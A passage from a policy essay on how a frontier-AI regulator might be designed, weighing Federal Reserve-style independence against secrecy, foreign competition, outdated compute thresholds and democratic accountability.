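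On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Powell privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. By June, the government was using export controls against two later models. Officials can also cite security to argue for leniency, for example if the armed forces want a model that the regulator would block. In either case, outsiders may not be able to tell a genuine reason from an excuse.

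The Council on Foreign Relations recommends deciding how a regulator will handle secrets before it has any, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. A small group inside the intelligence community would supply threat information to improve the tests, but the government wouldn't write the tests. The regulator would publish unclassified ratings, give developers more detail in confidence, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. This arrangement would protect the tests from some interference, but a president could still act on the classified findings without explaining why.

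Foreign competition weakens a strict rule in another way. A country with its own floating currency gets most of the benefit of low inflation whatever other countries do. But if it blocks a dangerous AI model, a foreign developer may release a similar one.

In the licensing example, the unsafe model was worth 10 and had an expected harm of 8, so a regulator would block it if it gave harm a weight above 1.25. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer will release an equally dangerous model, which criminals could use but law-abiding companies at home could not. Blocking the domestic model would prevent only 4 of expected harm, but the country would still give up the 10, so a regulator would have to give harm a weight above 2.5 to block it. A regulator that would have kept its promise without foreign competition might therefore break it, even if nobody pressured its officials.

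To reduce this problem, Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering foreign models that the American body hadn't certified, though he accepts that determined users would still get them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests international minimum standards, modelled on the Basel standards for banks, and agreements between countries to recognise each other's regulation, with penalties for countries whose rules are lax. Such agreements could make a strict national rule worth keeping. But governments negotiate them, so an AI regulator would depend on its government's foreign policy however well the law protected the regulator's leaders.

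### Rules that go out of date

The Fed announced its 2% inflation target in January 2012 and still uses it. AI rules may need replacing much sooner. Thomas would at first cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that few models reach. He admits that this measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model with the same ability would need only an eighth as much after three years, and the rule would no longer cover it.

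The Daily Record (2026) reports that bank regulators are for now overseeing banks' use of AI with broad principles, because AI is advancing much faster than they normally learn and write rules. Broad principles last longer than detailed rules, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether they are being followed.

Politicians could update the rules themselves, but each revision would give opponents another chance to weaken the regulator. If Congress had to renew the mandate every two years, and each renewal had a 10% chance of severely weakening it, the mandate would have about a 59% chance of surviving five renewals intact (0.9⁵). Letting the regulator update its own rules would avoid that risk but give it more discretion.

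Thomas would have the government supervisor update the threshold, because established companies would set it to suit themselves. After *Slaughter*, the president's appointees would then control who has to follow the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations would instead have the regulator certify a developer's safety procedures and keep monitoring its models, since a certificate for one version soon becomes outdated. The regulator would also say openly that its early findings were provisional. This approach seems wise, although a company can follow good procedures and still build a dangerous model.

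### Should an AI regulator resemble the Fed?

Mukunda wants a strong regulator insulated from politics and considers regulating AI "more important than the Fed, not less", because AI companies themselves say their technology could upend the economy or destroy humanity. The size of the danger is a good reason to want the government to keep its promises, but it also strengthens Roberts's argument that voters should be able to remove whoever is responsible.

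Others prefer to copy regulators that already deal with particular firms and products. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the AI Now Institute, argue that a licence for frontier models would resemble the permissions governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Regulating these industries is more relevant experience than setting monetary policy, though nuclear and aviation regulators have deferred too much to companies.

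Bank supervision is more flexible, but Skinner finds its standards vague. Tarullo (2026) similarly complains that American banking agencies haven't stated even a moderately specific principle to guide supervision.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the trade-offs in AI policy are "fundamentally political" and that a central regulator would cut short the process through which voters and politicians should settle them. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected that the American AI Safety Institute had no authority from Congress and too little accountability. A law creating a regulator would supply the missing authority, but it would address the wider objection about democratic control only if Congress also set the risk limit, as Tucker's principle would require.

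Some critics doubt that the Fed is a good model. Katz and Miran argue that its officials rarely face consequences for serious mistakes, such as dismissing the inflation of 2021 as temporary. They would let presidents fire the Fed's governors at will, but would balance this by giving more votes to the regional banks and letting state governors choose those banks' directors. Miran later served on the Fed's board as a Trump nominee. States could similarly choose some of an AI regulator's members, so that no single election would change its direction. However, courts might not let state appointees use federal power.

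Independent officials can also resist pressure too stubbornly. Tim Magnusson, an investment manager, thinks the Fed's dislike of Trump's bullying has clouded its judgement about when to cut rates. An AI regulator might likewise block a safe model because the president had publicly demanded its approval.

In *Just Another Administrative Agency*, Tankus (2025) criticises central bank independence from the left. He calls it anti-democratic to shield monetary policy on the grounds that the public would choose too much inflation, and he thinks the Fed deserves no more deference than a public health agency. But he wants expert agencies in general to have some protection from short-term politics, and mentions citizen juries as one way to give the public a say. On this view, an AI regulator wouldn't need the Fed's special status, only the independence that many American agencies had before *Slaughter*.
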